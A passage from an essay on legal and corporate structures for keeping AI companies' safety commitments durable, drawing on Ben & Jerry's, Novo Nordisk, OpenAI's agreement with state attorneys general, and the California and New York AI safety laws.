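The arrangement's main weakness was probably its division of power. The directors were responsible for the mission, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website and the payroll. The directors could protest or sue, but a lawsuit takes years. A safety board at an AI company would be in much the same position if it could object to a launch while managers controlled the chips, the staff and the release schedule. The new term limit exposes another weakness, because the directors' right to choose their successors is worth much less if somebody else can change who is eligible to serve.

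### What the case implies for OpenAI and Anthropic

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on an underrated risk. All three companies gave power over investors to "guardians", people who choose their own successors and decide how much profit to give up for a mission. Critics usually say guardians will do too little for the mission, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Profit is easy to measure and reward but benefit to society isn't, so a company can't design incentives that lead guardians to balance the two well, and if investors can't remove them either, nobody corrects their mistakes.

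Guardians can then harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales in Israel, but their attempt led to the sales becoming permanent. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman at least partly over safety, but he returned, most of the directors lost their seats, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less exposed because a large enough majority of its stockholders can dismiss the trustees. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect few companies to adopt guardians without one.

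The warning about overreach is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only three companies, and the harm to Unilever is hard to separate from its other troubles. The paper reports that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the boycott announcement, but also that it released disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when other causes had more time to contribute. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but he had also just failed to buy a large consumer-health business.

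The directors' campaign also won a commitment from Unilever. In the settlement, the company agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct help for them, though the directors later said that it hadn't kept this promise. It's debatable whether the directors had strayed from their mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the listed priorities of the directors' company were things like sustainable farming and charity, and that its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles referred to eliminating injustices in "international communities". Both sides could find support in the text, so I think the drafting deserves more criticism than the directors.

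The case for the kill switch depends on investors using it well. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the trustees alone when humanity is really at risk and to remove them only when they behave unreasonably. That may be right when everyone can see the danger. But in the more likely dispute, the trustees think a model is dangerous, the tests are ambiguous, and a delay would cost investors billions. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, which is probably more worrying than doing too much for anyone who wants safety commitments to outlast the leaders who championed them.

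### Foundation ownership: Novo Nordisk

A foundation with a controlling stake in a company can protect its purpose as an owner, without having to sue. Foundations control many large Danish companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk, with little more than a quarter of the shares, and it appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors. Its charter forbids it to sell the shares that give it control. *AI Governance*, by the venture investor Variant, discusses this restriction.

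The best-known evidence that foundation-owned companies last comes from Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues, who have compared Danish ones with other companies. The estimate usually quoted from their work is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. They also found that foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often. Earlier work by Thomsen found that listed companies under foundation control performed about as well financially as other listed companies.

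Part of this striking gap in survival probably reflects which companies get a foundation. Founders tend to set one up after a company has succeeded and survived the years in which most young companies fail. A fairer comparison would measure survival from the handover and match each company with another of the same age, industry and profitability. The gap might well remain, but I would expect it to be smaller.

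It is also unclear how far evidence from these companies applies to commitments that cost money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated objectives are to give the company a stable basis for its commercial and research work, and to support medical research, hospital research and humanitarian causes. Dividends fund its grants, so, as Fried and Reiter argue, the foundation usually wants what other shareholders want. The same is true of the American chocolate maker Hershey, where a trust that funds a school holds roughly 80% of the votes. An AI developer's nonprofit may have to stop a profitable product, a choice that a foundation dependent on dividends rarely faces.

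Novo Nordisk also shows how quickly a controlling foundation can change a company's leadership. In 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs and its share price had fallen sharply, the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how much of the board to replace. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Less than four weeks later, shareholders elected a new board under Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company. The foundation had enough votes to decide the election by itself.

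The legal protection worked as designed, since the foundation kept control. But it protected only the foundation's power to choose a strategy, not any particular strategy. At a foundation-owned AI company, the same protection would shield a safety programme from investors, but the foundation's current board could still weaken or end it. Variant makes the related point that the other shareholders can't vote out a foundation that goes astray.

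Sometimes a public official can step in instead. In 2002, more than half a century after Milton Hershey's death, Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, and they gave up the sale. Something similar has since happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, so state officials had a say when it wanted to change its structure. In December 2024 it proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company and become a large shareholder. Delaware's attorney general supervises the nonprofit because OpenAI registered it there, and California's does because it operates and holds assets there. After discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

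OpenAI is the clearest case of a legal protection holding when a company had reasons to abandon it. Its leaders wanted a more conventional company, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the limit on investors' profits. The nonprofit kept control even though the company, still led by its founder Altman, had proposed ending that control. The limit on profits did not survive.

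The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises OpenAI's promises to Delaware, and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out similar terms in full. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

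The agreement also protects the Safety and Security Committee, which has to remain part of the nonprofit. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Managers therefore can't remove this power by loosening the Preparedness Framework. The committee's chair can't be a director of the business, but can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors.

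A less obvious clause requires the business to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If they can't agree on how much is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A board that wanted independent safety research could use this clause to demand people and technology for it. But the clause sets no amount, and the board could instead use it for health or education projects.

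The agreement no longer depends on OpenAI's founders, but the attorneys general must enforce it. California can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, but Fried and Reiter see no one else who would clearly have the right to sue over the mission, and they doubt that state officials will always have the will or the means. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue, which the state would be reluctant to lose. Both attorneys general are elected officials who will eventually leave, so enforcement may depend on whether their successors care about the agreement.

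Critics disagree about how much OpenAI conceded. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attempt to fire Altman was arguably such evidence, though its failure supports his broader doubt. At first, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two, including the committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

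The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and it has no separate procedure for amendments. OpenAI would presumably have to persuade the attorney general to accept new terms. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI try this if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

Some changes require only advance notice. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the business, or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance. Notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but not an automatic veto. The nonprofit's control also rests on a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's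 own board decide whether to give them up. The directors would still have legal duties to the mission, but a future board could argue that surrendering control served the mission.

The committee's power is harder to judge than the nonprofit's survival. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but it isn't clear whether the committee ordered the delay or managers chose it. Better evidence of its power would be the committee stopping a release that managers wanted and that was permitted under the company's thresholds.

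### State laws on advanced AI

A contract or trust binds only one company. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two AI developers would achieve little if competitors without guardians took the opportunities those developers gave up. A law can avoid this problem by putting the same duties on every large developer.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards and protects its models from theft. It must follow that framework and may not make materially false statements about whether it has. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days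 and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill legislators originally passed.

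These laws make it much riskier for a new chief executive to leave a safety policy on the website but stop following it. Doing so could now be illegal, and employees who report it have some protection. This matters because outsiders find it hard to tell when a company has stopped following its own policy.

The laws do much less to stop a new leader from changing the policy. In California a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Requiring companies to follow their own policies may even encourage them to promise less, since a vague policy is harder to violate. In any law of this kind, including Illinois's SB 315, the duty to have a policy is separate from any duty to meet a particular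 standard.

Neither the California nor the New York law requires a set amount of staff, money or computing power for safety. A new leader could cut a safety team in half and still comply, as long as the company did what its current framework said. The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that. Bad publicity and the risk of further investigation may deter such a company more than the fine.

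### Durability against flexibility

A rule that prevents successors from weakening a commitment may also prevent them from improving it. If OpenAI had written its 2023 computing pledge into its charter as a fixed number of chips, the Superalignment team would have had a much stronger claim to them, but a few years later the number would look small and the chips would be out of date. If a law had required Anthropic to keep using its first set of tests, the company would still be spending time on quick biology tests that no longer provide much information.

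Vague rules last longer but are harder to enforce. Variant, an investor, argues that courts can enforce only what they can check against the facts. It says no court has held a public benefit corporation to its mission in the fifteen years since the first law creating such companies. The argument is general, but Ben & Jerry's fits it fairly well. The terms of its sale in 2000 let the social mission evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history. That flexibility was sensible at the time, but twenty years later the company and its buyer were in court over who could decide what the mission required.

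One way to ease the problem is to keep the decision-maker fixed and let the detailed rules change. OpenAI's agreement gives a committee the power to halt a release regardless of the current thresholds, so the thresholds can improve as testing improves without affecting that power. But this approach depends on whether the committee's members are willing to use their power, and legal protection was supposed to reduce this dependence on particular people.

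Another option is a one-way rule, under which a company can tighten its safety policy alone but needs outside consent to loosen it. The idea is attractive, but it can be hard to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic's 2026 revision removed a duty to pause and added regular risk reports, and reasonable people disagreed about whether the result was worse. A one-way rule could also discourage companies from experimenting with new tests, since they would need outside consent to drop a burdensome test that proved useless.

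Requiring a delay before a developer weakens a safety commitment may be a better compromise. Before Anthropic went public, its charter gave its trustees five days' notice of some major transactions, and California gets 21 days' notice of certain changes at OpenAI. SB 53 lets a company explain a change to its framework after making it. A developer could promise to announce any cut to a safety commitment six months ahead, with a narrow exception for emergencies, and give an outside body the right to enforce the delay. The developer could still correct a bad rule, and the delay would not stop a determined chief executive from abandoning a good one. But the chief executive would have to defend the decision while the researchers who stood to lose computing chips were still there to respond.
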